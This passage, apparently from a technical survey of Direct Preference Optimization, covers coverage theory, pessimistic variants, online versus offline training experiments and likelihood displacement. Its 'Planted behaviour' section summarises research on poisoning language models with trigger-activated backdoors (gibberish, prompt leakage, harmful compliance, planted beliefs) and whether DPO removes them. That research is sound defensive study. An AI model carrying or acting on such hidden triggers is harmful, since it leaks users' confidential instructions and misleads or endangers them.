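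Without global coverage, the guarantee fails completely. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of one half each and a third a probability of zero. With beta at 1, start from the optimal policy and lower the implicit rewards of the first two responses by 0.01. The error is tiny, but their probabilities now add up to 0.99, so the third response gets the remaining 0.01. The KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, and J is minus infinity.

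C is infinite only when a response has zero probability. A language model gives every response some probability, so C is always finite, but it is enormous. The 300-token response from the first section has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, which alone forces C above 10⁹⁰ and makes the bound useless in practice.

RLHF requires a weaker coverage condition than DPO. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping them. The RLHF policy does at least as well on its own objective as the reference model, and its average score can be at most 2R higher, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Coverage therefore has to hold only for policies within that divergence. The bound for RLHF has the same form as the one for DPO, with a constant that is never larger and can be much smaller. The constant can still be large, because a policy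 with a modest average divergence can have an extreme probability ratio to the reference model on a few responses.

The result about DPO uses "necessary" in a narrow sense. It rules out a guarantee but does not predict how often real runs go wrong. Song and colleagues show that a terrible policy can have an accurate implicit reward on the covered responses. Gopalan and colleagues object that nobody has shown DPO would arrive at such a policy. Their objection seems logically right to me, and it fits the calculation above, in which gradient descent moved C down to 0.13 rather than up to 0.95.

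Song and colleagues tested the remedy the theory suggests. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), uses the ordinary DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, which need no labels. The results below are for Reddit summaries, with Pythia models from 2023.

| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from reference |
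|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, on UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09.

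HyPO has to generate text during training, and its win rate on summaries remained below PPO's. It also can't distinguish between good and bad departures from the reference model. In the three-response example, many policies make A nine times as likely as B. The one closest to the reference model gives C a probability of about 0.27, whether C is the best response or the worst.

Finding out about C requires a label. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) propose a different method with nearly the same name. It samples new responses during training, has them labelled and mixes them with old pairs. An added term encourages the policy to try responses unlike those it has already produced. They prove that the old pairs can reduce the number of new labels needed, even if the old pairs are so poor that any offline method might fail on them alone.

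### When more labels do not help

Besides coverage and the number of labels, the result of DPO can also depend on how often each pair of responses is compared. In the one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues in the previous section, the reference model was uniform, so coverage was as good as it could be. DPO still made the best response less likely, because most of the pairs compared the other two responses.

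The result there depends heavily on the mix of comparisons. With beta at 10, those unbalanced pairs lead to θ = 0.1 and lower the average reward from 2 to 1.97. If the dataset instead contains all three comparisons in equal numbers, the same loss has its minimum near θ = −0.04. The best response now becomes more likely, and the average reward rises to about 2.01. The two cases have the same labellers, true rewards and policy, and differ only in which responses are compared.

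If the policy can represent the true rewards, the proportions stop mattering once there are enough labels of every kind. Otherwise, the result still depends on the proportions, and collecting more pairs in the same proportions only makes it more precise. Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with idealised RLHF, in which the average true reward can't fall below the reference model's. Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss that can account for the part of the reward the policy can't express. In their tests on language models, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO. Their analysis relies on a large beta, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, so it is less reliable for runs in which the policy moves far from it.

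### Pessimistic methods

Another approach, called pessimism, leaves the gaps in the data but makes the policy cautious where there are few comparisons. Suppose two responses have almost equal estimated rewards, but one estimate rests on hundreds of comparisons and the other on two. DPO and RLHF both favour the response with the higher estimate, however uncertain it is, whereas a pessimistic method lowers the uncertain estimate.

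In theory, a pessimistic method needs less data coverage than DPO, whose guarantee requires data that cover every policy. A pessimistic method can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as any particular policy the data cover, even if the data leave out others, so it is enough for the dataset to represent good answers well.

Chi-squared preference optimisation, a variant of DPO from 2024, achieves this by changing the penalty. The chi-squared divergence is the average, over responses from the reference model, of (π/π_ref − 1)². Adding half of it to the KL divergence changes the implicit reward from β log(π/π_ref) to

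β [ log(π/π_ref) + π/π_ref ]

The extra term penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. Suppose the reference model produces a response once in 1,000 samples, and noise in the labels makes its reward appear to be 5, while all other responses have a reward of 0. With beta at 1, the optimal policy would produce that response about 13% of the time under the KL penalty alone and about 0.45% of the time under the combined penalty.

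The new loss also breaks the tie in the three-response example, giving 0.022 for the first policy and 0.096 for the second. It still doesn't determine C's probability, because many other policies have a loss of 0.022. The method's guarantee assumes that the responses in the pairs come from the reference model, which would have produced C in a fifth of its samples.

That assumption often fails. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, which includes responses from GPT-4. Developers don't have access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they can't calculate how likely the data source was to produce a given response. The paper's method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation (PEPO), doesn't require this probability.

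PEPO splits the pairs into equal subsets and trains a separate policy on each, using small add-on sets of weights to save memory. For each prompt, it rescales the policies' probabilities so that they are comparable on responses in the data. It then gives every response the lowest of its rescaled values across the policies, and divides by the total to turn these values into probabilities.

Suppose two such policies are the two in the table. The rescaling divides by the geometric mean of each policy's ratios π/π_ref for A and B, which is 0.6 for the first policy and 0.0375 for the second.

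| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, rescaled | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Second policy, rescaled | 1.2 | 0.13 | 25.3 |
| Lower value | 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| After dividing by the total | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The policies assign similar values to A and B, which the data cover, but very different values to C. PEPO uses the lower value for C and so recovers the first policy. This works only because the values for C differ. All the policies start from the same model, and if they all wrongly raise C, PEPO will raise it too.

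In tests with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion, Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO. Their proof covers only the case in which every response to every prompt has its own independent probability, so it does not account for shared parameters. Generation also takes more compute. The exact procedure draws a response from one policy and accepts or rejects it according to the others, and it takes longest on prompts where the policies differ most. A version that needs less compute combines the policies token by token.

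### Planted behaviour

Researchers can test what DPO leaves unchanged by planting a behaviour in the model beforehand. They usually plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. If the trigger never appears in the preference pairs, the pairs contain no direct evidence of the backdoor.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with 0.1% of the pretraining text planted by the researchers. They then applied SFT and DPO, using one dataset of helpful conversations and one about safety. Three of the four planted behaviours survived both stages:

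- One trigger made the model write gibberish. After DPO it still worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the model's text looked normal.
- Another made the model repeat the text of its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model.
- A false belief or a preference for one product needed no trigger, and it continued to shift the model's comparisons.
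- A trigger that should have made the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably make it less safe.

The safety data may explain the exception. They contained many harmful requests with safe answers preferred, so they covered the behaviour even though they lacked the trigger. No comparable data covered gibberish or leaked prompts. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models had too little pretraining to answer harmful requests coherently. With the trigger present, these models often produced broken text.

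Since SFT came before DPO, the experiment does not isolate DPO's effect. SFT may remove a backdoor by itself, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found in tests that used no DPO.

A more direct test at first seems to count against the idea that DPO leaves behaviour alone when the preference pairs don't cover it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during SFT in Llama-3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger made the models comply with harmful requests, and before DPO it could succeed more than 90% of the time. DPO on clean pairs without the trigger reduced its success rate to near zero in all four models.

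Those pairs came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so the preferred response to a harmful request was again the safer one. Adding a trigger phrase changes a request very little, and the shared parameters apparently extended the correction to requests containing the trigger. I read the two studies together as evidence that it matters more for the pairs to cover the behaviour than the trigger. Neither study was designed to test that. A cleaner experiment would plant several behaviours during SFT and vary which of them the DPO pairs address.

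Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean DPO deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is that poisoning both the SFT data and the preference pairs produced a stronger backdoor than putting the same total amount of poison in either one alone. But the preference pairs in those runs were poisoned throughout DPO, so they may have kept the backdoor active rather than reactivated it. In a three-stage run on Llama-3 8B, with clean DPO between poisoned SFT and PPO with a poisoned reward model, the backdoor did not return. The same kind of poisoning had succeeded without the DPO stage. This suggests that DPO did more than deactivate the backdoor, at least for that model and that way of trying to bring the behaviour back.

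### What DPO changes inside the model

The loss also does not determine how a network achieves the required probabilities. A model may stop producing a bad response because it has lost the ability or because something now prevents it from using that ability. Two models that differ in this way have the same loss if they give the same probabilities to the responses in the preference pairs.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this in GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019. Here the pairs did include examples of the fault. The researchers generated 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, with one ordinary and one toxic continuation in each pair. They trained with DPO until the loss on held-out pairs stopped improving, which took about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell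 from 0.453 to 0.208, while general prediction quality got only slightly worse.

Before training, the researchers had located vectors in the network's weights that promote toxic words when activated. DPO barely changed these vectors or any other parameter, but many tiny changes across the layers shifted the network's internal state so that it activated the toxic vectors less. The researchers restored the toxic behaviour by making those vectors easier to activate again.

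A follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that this explains only part of the effect. In several models, the researchers set the activations of the neurons that most obviously promote toxic words to their post-DPO values and left the rest of the network as it was before DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the reduction therefore depended on changes elsewhere in the network, which a developer who checked only those neurons would miss.

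## Fixed pairs against fresh samples: the experiments

The theory in the previous section gives reasons to expect DPO on fixed pairs to perform worse than methods that sample from the current policy, but it doesn't predict by how much. Experiments since 2024 have measured the gap. Its cause is hard to isolate because a typical PPO run differs from a typical DPO run in three ways that could each produce it: PPO learns from the policy's latest responses, scores them with a separate reward model, and uses a different loss.

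### DPO and PPO in 2024

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on dialogue and programming. One of the datasets it uses, SafeRLHF, has over 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The paper treats the more helpful response as preferred if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B, scored by the dataset's evaluation models, with helpfulness measured relative to an earlier model trained on the same data. In iterative DPO, the latest model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO runs again.

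| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
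| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the first SFT model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after the further SFT | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Further SFT and filtering raised offline DPO's share of safe responses from 55.4% to 95.8% without any new samples. The SFT brought the starting model closer to the responses in the pairs, and the filtering removed comparisons with little information about safety. The last filter reduced helpfulness because it removed pairs of safe responses, from which the model learned to be helpful. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but was much less helpful.

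On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 compared responses from PPO and offline DPO. It preferred PPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. When iterative DPO replaced offline DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 36% of comparisons and DPO's in 28%.

Programming produced the largest differences. Code Llama 34B solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in the APPS benchmark after SFT, counting a problem as solved if any of five programs passed its tests. PPO raised this to 44.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%. On CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, each model could generate 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten that passed the public tests. The SFT model solved 15.2%, PPO 22.4% and iterative DPO 3.2%. Offline DPO solved none, and after one pass through the data it often wrote meaningless code.

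Two details weaken the conclusion that PPO is simply better. For APPS, the researchers sampled five programs per problem to build DPO's pairs. If none was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, so the "fresh" pairs for hard problems included text the model had not generated. PPO also needed careful tuning. With small batches and no normalisation of its reward signal, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the SFT model. With Code Llama 7B, even tuned PPO scored 29.4%, against 30.0% for SFT. PPO's weak results in the original DPO experiments of 2023 may therefore be due more to the implementations than to the method.

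### Five explanations for the gap

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed one of the confounds by using the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), in both arms. IPO, a method related to DPO, pushes the relative margin towards a fixed target. The arms differed only in the source of the training pairs.

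They simulated human judgement with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which relabelled four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these labels. The online arm first used the same labels to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled pairs sampled from the current policy. Neither arm had access to any other preference data. The 11-billion-parameter model also determined the final win rates.

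Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and did better at most levels of KL divergence from the SFT model. The tuning favoured offline training, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, betas and training lengths for it but used only one setting for online training. They then tested five explanations for the gap.

The first was that online training covers a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. In the original order, this reproduced the online run exactly, as expected. In random order, the same pairs gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the result came much closer to online training. Only heavy shuffling made the results worse.

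This result rules out variety alone as the explanation, but not coverage in the previous section's sense. Changing the order sends training down a different path, so the new policy soon differs from all the policies that generated the data. The saved pairs cover what the online run's policies would generate, which may differ from what the new policy would.

The second explanation was that offline responses are too poor. To test it, the researchers sampled both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Results did improve when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, where training begins.

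A third possibility was that offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad. The separate preference model was more accurate, reaching 70% to 90% on its training data, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate among offline policies, and the online policies wrote better responses even though they ranked the fixed pairs correctly less than half the time.

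Changing the loss didn't remove the gap either. One experiment trained the policy only on the better response of each pair, as in SFT. Online training still did better, except on the Chatbot Arena data. But offline training on the shuffled online pairs did about as well as online training, so variety does seem to explain the gap with this loss.

Finally, the researchers tried policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks tested, the shuffled online pairs became much more competitive as models grew. Ordinary offline data also narrowed the gap, but slowly. Given this trend, it is risky to apply the 770-million-parameter results to current models, which are far larger and start from much better SFT.

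### When fresh samples make little difference

Fresh samples should matter most when training has to move the policy a long way. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with rewards that depended only on a response's length. In one task, shorter was always better, so the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the reference model already produced often.

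They varied how many responses PPO collected before each round of updates. With larger collections, more of the updates used responses from an outdated policy. This slowed learning in the first task but made almost no difference in the second. A third task was a harder version of the first, with the preference data skewed towards very short responses, far from those the reference model generated. Fresh samples had a larger advantage in this task than in the first.

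Tajwar and colleagues also ran DPO on fresh samples. They sampled several responses from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model and built preference pairs from the ranking. In the two tasks that required the policy to change a lot, this version learned faster and ended with a better policy than either offline DPO or PPO. All the methods performed similarly when the target was the average length.

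The proposed explanation is that DPO's loss quickly moves probability from worse responses to better ones, while fresh sampling keeps supplying responses that the current policy is likely to write. Offline DPO uses the same loss without fresh sampling. It still beat SFT trained on the chosen responses in the tasks that needed a large shift in probability, and on UltraFeedback with a Mistral 7B model.

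Old samples also harmed some methods less than others. PPO could take eight update steps on each sample with no loss of performance, probably because it ignores samples whose probability has changed too much. Training on only the best of several samples did better with two steps per sample but worse with many more.

### One round of iterative DPO

DPO needs only pairs, so a developer can keep the loss and replace the data as training proceeds. One round has four steps.

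1. **Sample.** The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt.
2. **Label.** A person, a reward model or a program that checks answers judges the responses, and the developer forms pairs from the results. With numerical scores, a common choice is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. With right and wrong answers, the developer can draw one response from each group.
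3. **Train.** The policy takes a number of DPO steps on the new pairs.
4. **Reset or keep the reference.** Xu and colleagues made the newly trained policy the reference for the next round. Others keep the original SFT model throughout.

The choice in step 4 changes the optimum. If each round reaches its optimum and the reference is then reset, four rounds multiply a response's probability by exp(r/β) four times, which gives the same result as one round with β divided by four.

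A round can run through the whole prompt set before the sampling model receives new weights. In semi-online training, the sampling model receives them after every few updates, and in fully online DPO, it receives them after every update.

The loop takes much more compute than offline DPO. For a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, with about 64,000 prompts, three rounds with two responses per prompt require 384,000 generated responses and as many reward-model scores. Some of that work produces no pairs. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time and writes eight solutions, all eight are correct in 43% of cases, and the developer has to skip the prompt.

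People can rarely label at this pace, so a reward model or a program usually does it instead, and its labels determine what the policy learns. The policy's own implicit reward could provide the labels without a separate reward model, but it is less accurate than an explicit reward model on unfamiliar responses, so Lin and colleagues recommend the explicit model for iterative DPO.

### How often to sample

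*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison on a more recent model. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied only how many updates passed before the sampling model received the new weights. In the offline runs, the sampling model never received new weights, so all the responses came from the starting model.

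They also ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those scoring above the group's average. Like PPO, GRPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning it directly estimates how to change the policy to increase the average reward.

They trained one set of models on mathematics, where a program checked each answer against a reference answer. They trained another on prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, where a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses. The first three columns below are the mathematics models' accuracies. The last two are the conversation models' scores on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

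| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| New weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| New weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| New weights every 5 updates | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
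| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's improvement over the starting model on every benchmark. In mathematics, refreshing the weights used for sampling every 100 updates worked as well as always sampling from the latest weights. On conversations, refreshing them every 10 updates nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but was seven points behind on Arena-Hard, and an interval of 100 made training unstable. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates made a full pass through the data.

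In the same experiments, the results depended heavily on the labeller. Online DPO on conversations, using only the reward model's scores, cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Responses also tended to grow longer because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for length when choosing a checkpoint. When they trained one model on both kinds of prompt, with the answer checker for mathematics and the reward model for conversation, it reached 57.3% on Math500 and did slightly better on the conversation benchmarks than the model trained on conversations alone.

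### Why each round makes the next more useful

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim and colleagues explain mathematically why repeated sampling helps. The first round brings the policy closer to the optimal one. The updated policy's samples then resemble the optimal policy's more closely, so the next batch of labels gives more information about the remaining differences.

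In simplified form, their bound on the error after a round is

(new error)² = c × C(old error) / n

where n is the number of pairs in the round, c is a constant and C measures how poorly a policy at that distance from the optimum covers the optimal policy's responses. C can grow exponentially with distance, and e^(2 × error) is always an upper bound for it.

Suppose the error starts at 3 and c/n is 0.001. With that upper bound for C, the first round reduces the error to 0.64, the second to 0.06 and the third to 0.034, and it then levels off near 0.033. If the developer instead drew all the pairs for four rounds from the starting model, the bound would be 0.32, about ten times higher. Most of those pairs would compare responses that the optimal policy rarely generates.

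The guarantee requires batches large enough for the first round to make progress. With batches fifty times smaller, the bound after one round would be 4.5, worse than the starting error of 3. The theory also assumes a simple family of policies, with fixed numerical features for every response, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real language models satisfy neither assumption, so the theory explains a mechanism but can't predict how many rounds a particular model needs.

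Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on Reddit summaries with Pythia 1.4B. One arm drew new samples for each of five rounds, and the other made five passes over the first round's pairs. A reward model labelled all the pairs. Over five repetitions, the arm with new samples improved quickly, while the arm with fixed pairs stopped improving early and then got worse.

A repeat of the comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback prompts. Three passes over fixed pairs raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%, while three rounds of fresh samples raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. One fresh round was therefore worse than three passes over fixed pairs, which achieved about 70% of the gain from all three fresh rounds. Neither method was consistently better on other benchmarks. Fixed pairs scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models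 repeat common misconceptions (57.2 against 55.5), and fresh samples scored higher on GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics (77.3 against 76.5).

### Separating the causes

The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues best isolate the effect of where the responses come from. In each, the offline pairs came from the starting model and both arms used the same labeller and loss, so a better labeller or loss cannot explain why the runs with newer samples did better.

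The number of different pairs may explain some of the gap between online and offline training. Kim and colleagues' three fresh rounds used three times as many labelled pairs as their offline run. Lanchantin and colleagues' conversation runs could make about 47 passes over their 1,000 prompts, and if the offline run reused one set of pairs, it repeated the same few comparisons while the online run kept receiving new ones. Tang and colleagues controlled for this by training on the same pairs in shuffled order, and most of the gap remained, but they used IPO and much smaller models. To settle the question for a current model, researchers could draw as many different pairs from the starting model as the online run uses, and train on those.

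Fresh samples have some value even without labels, as the HyPO results in the previous section showed. When Song and colleagues extended training on Reddit summaries to five passes, HyPO still kept the policy closer to the reference model than DPO did. HyPO and DPO scored almost the same on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, averaging 65.5 and 65.3 respectively.

A separate reward model usually generalises better to new responses, but the evidence that this causes the gap between fixed pairs and fresh samples is weaker. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, policies that ranked pairs more accurately didn't write better responses. A reward model's ability to score unlabelled responses may matter more, because it makes large-scale fresh sampling possible.

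This is puzzling because a reward model trained on the fixed pairs contains no information that the pairs lack. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, tested several explanations and found most support for the idea that, on many tasks, recognising a good response is easier than producing one. A simple reward model can therefore learn to judge responses well from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

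The same idea doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses less accurately, as the route-finding test by Razin and colleagues showed.

The studies disagree about the effect of the loss. Xu and colleagues found that PPO clearly beat iterative DPO on code, whereas Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO on fresh samples beat PPO in their length tasks. In the 2025 comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO were level in mathematics, and each won one of the two conversation benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a DPO loss that uses every correct-incorrect pair in a group, and then added GRPO's loss to it, but neither change made a substantial difference.

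The newer results suggest that the loss matters less than how recently the samples were generated, at least for mathematics and conversation with an 8-billion-parameter model. They don't overturn the results on code, because Xu and colleagues tested a form of iterative DPO that was further from online training than the 2025 version. They refreshed their data much less often and sometimes used solutions from the dataset as chosen responses.

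### The case for fixed pairs

Offline DPO is cheaper and simpler to run. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate responses, and their software had to keep sending updated weights from the training GPUs to the others. An offline run needs only the training GPUs. It also needs no labeller during training, a decisive advantage when the labels come from doctors, lawyers or others whose judgements take weeks to collect.

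A fixed dataset can also serve many runs. A developer can inspect it, remove bad pairs, try five values of beta on identical data and later use it to train another model. The SafeRLHF results show how much filtering can achieve. In an online run, changing the settings also changes the responses and therefore the training data, so it is harder to tell why one run did better than another.

The evidence on stability is more mixed, because online training has failures of its own. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses could suddenly become very short when the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy fell too. The policies also used a much less varied vocabulary. But DPO training in general sometimes diverged without warning in their experiments, and a larger epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, helped. Offline runs can also deteriorate when they go on too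 long, as happened with the Reddit summaries.

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) accept that online training often gives better results but argue that offline methods are still worth developing, especially ones that go beyond DPO's loss. The size of the offline gains supports their argument. If the reference model already writes good responses fairly often, as in the average-length task, fixed pairs may be enough.

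Developers can also combine fixed pairs with fresh samples. In mathematics, semi-online training performed no worse when the model generating responses received new weights only every 100 updates, so many machines could generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update. In theoretical work, Kim and colleagues mix samples from the current policy with an equal share of fixed comparisons, chosen before training to be informative about every feature of the responses. Under their assumptions, two rounds are then enough, however poorly the starting model covers the best responses.

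## Why the chosen response can become less likely

The earlier example of two policies with equal loss showed that the DPO loss can fall while the chosen responses become less likely. It doesn't explain why this happens so often in training, even though the gradient explicitly pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement. By their definition, it has occurred when training has reduced the loss and

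average log π_after(chosen | x) < average log π_before(chosen | x)

where both averages run over the pairs in the dataset. Without the averages, the same inequality defines displacement for a single pair. If training starts from the reference model, as it usually does, the inequality means that the chosen responses have a negative average log-ratio.

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability the chosen response loses goes to other responses. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

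Other researchers use the term more loosely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) applies it to held-out pairs, where the average log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell after DPO. In *ACPO* (2026), which concerns models that read images, the chosen responses' implicit reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. The formal definition would not count this decline from a peak, because a reward of +2 means the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model.

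### If every response had its own score

In the earlier calculation with three responses, each response had its own score, or logit, and training on a pair moved only the scores of its two responses. If a step raises the chosen response's score by δ and lowers the rejected one's by δ, the new probability of the chosen response is

1 / ( 1 + e^(−2δ) × π(rejected)/π(chosen) + e^(−δ) × π(all others)/π(chosen) )

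Both fractions in the denominator shrink as δ grows, so the chosen response becomes more likely after a step of any size. This agrees with the one-step rule of Kim and colleagues, which describes only the direct effect of the labels. So in a real network, a step on one pair can lower the chosen response's probability only through parameters that the responses share.

### No, Never and Yes

This is easy to see in the last layer of a language model. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector W of the same length, and the token's score is the inner product W · h, the sum of the products of matching entries. All tokens share the hidden state, so changing it changes every score at once.

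A toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens, with fixed output vectors No (2, 1), Never (2, 0) and Yes (0, 3). Its hidden state is (2.14, 1.79), so No scores 6.07, Never 4.28 and Yes 5.37. DPO trains the model to prefer No over Never. The margin between their scores grows fastest when the hidden state moves along the difference of their vectors, (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). A step of 0.5 in that direction moves the hidden state to (2.14, 2.29).

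| | No | Never | Yes | Log-probability gap, No minus Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| After a step on the shared hidden state | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 2.29 |
| After a step on independent scores | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 2.29 |

Both steps widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by 0.5, so the DPO loss is the same after either. "No" becomes more likely when the scores are independent, but with a shared hidden state it loses almost a third of its probability and "Yes" becomes the most likely answer.

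This happens because No and Never have the same first entry, which the subtraction removes. Yes has a larger entry than No along the direction that remains. As the hidden state moves in that direction, each token's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its entry minus the probability-weighted average entry. The entries are 1 for No, 0 for Never and 3 for Yes, so the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.5. The log-probability of No therefore changes at a rate of −0.5, that of Never at −1.5 and that of Yes at +1.5.

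The outcome depends on the rejected token as much as on the chosen one. If No had been preferred to Yes, the hidden state would have moved along (2, −2), and a step of the same length would have given probabilities of 0.74 for No, 0.18 for Never and 0.09 for Yes.

This result depends on keeping the output vectors fixed. If training updates them too, it adds a multiple of the hidden state to No's vector and subtracts the same multiple from Never's. With equal learning rates, this contributes about +3.9 to No's rate of change, which outweighs the −0.5 from the hidden state. No would fall only if the hidden state's learning rate were at least about eight times that of the output vectors. In a real model, the hidden state may well move that much faster because it depends on the parameters of every layer below. The example shows only that displacement is possible.

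### When the gradients overlap

A more general condition covers every parameter in the network. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write g_c for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_r for that of the rejected response. After one small DPO step on the pair, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

chosen: C × ( ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r )

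rejected: C × ( g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖² )

where C is the learning rate times beta times the gradient weight. The inner product g_c · g_r measures how far an update that raises one response also raises the other. If it exceeds the squared length of the chosen response's gradient, the chosen response becomes less likely.

If we count only the hidden state, the gradients in the example are (0.6, −0.5) for No and (0.6, −1.5) for Never. Their squared lengths are 0.61 and 2.61, and their inner product is 1.11. The rates of change are therefore proportional to 0.61 − 1.11 = −0.5 for No and 1.11 − 2.61 = −1.5 for Never, the same as before.

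The condition also allows the opposite failure. If the inner product exceeds the squared length of the rejected response's gradient, training makes both responses more likely, including the one it was supposed to suppress. Yuan and colleagues saw the two log-probabilities rise together in one case on Reddit summaries and fall together in another. They often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which leads to a joint fall when the inner product is large enough.

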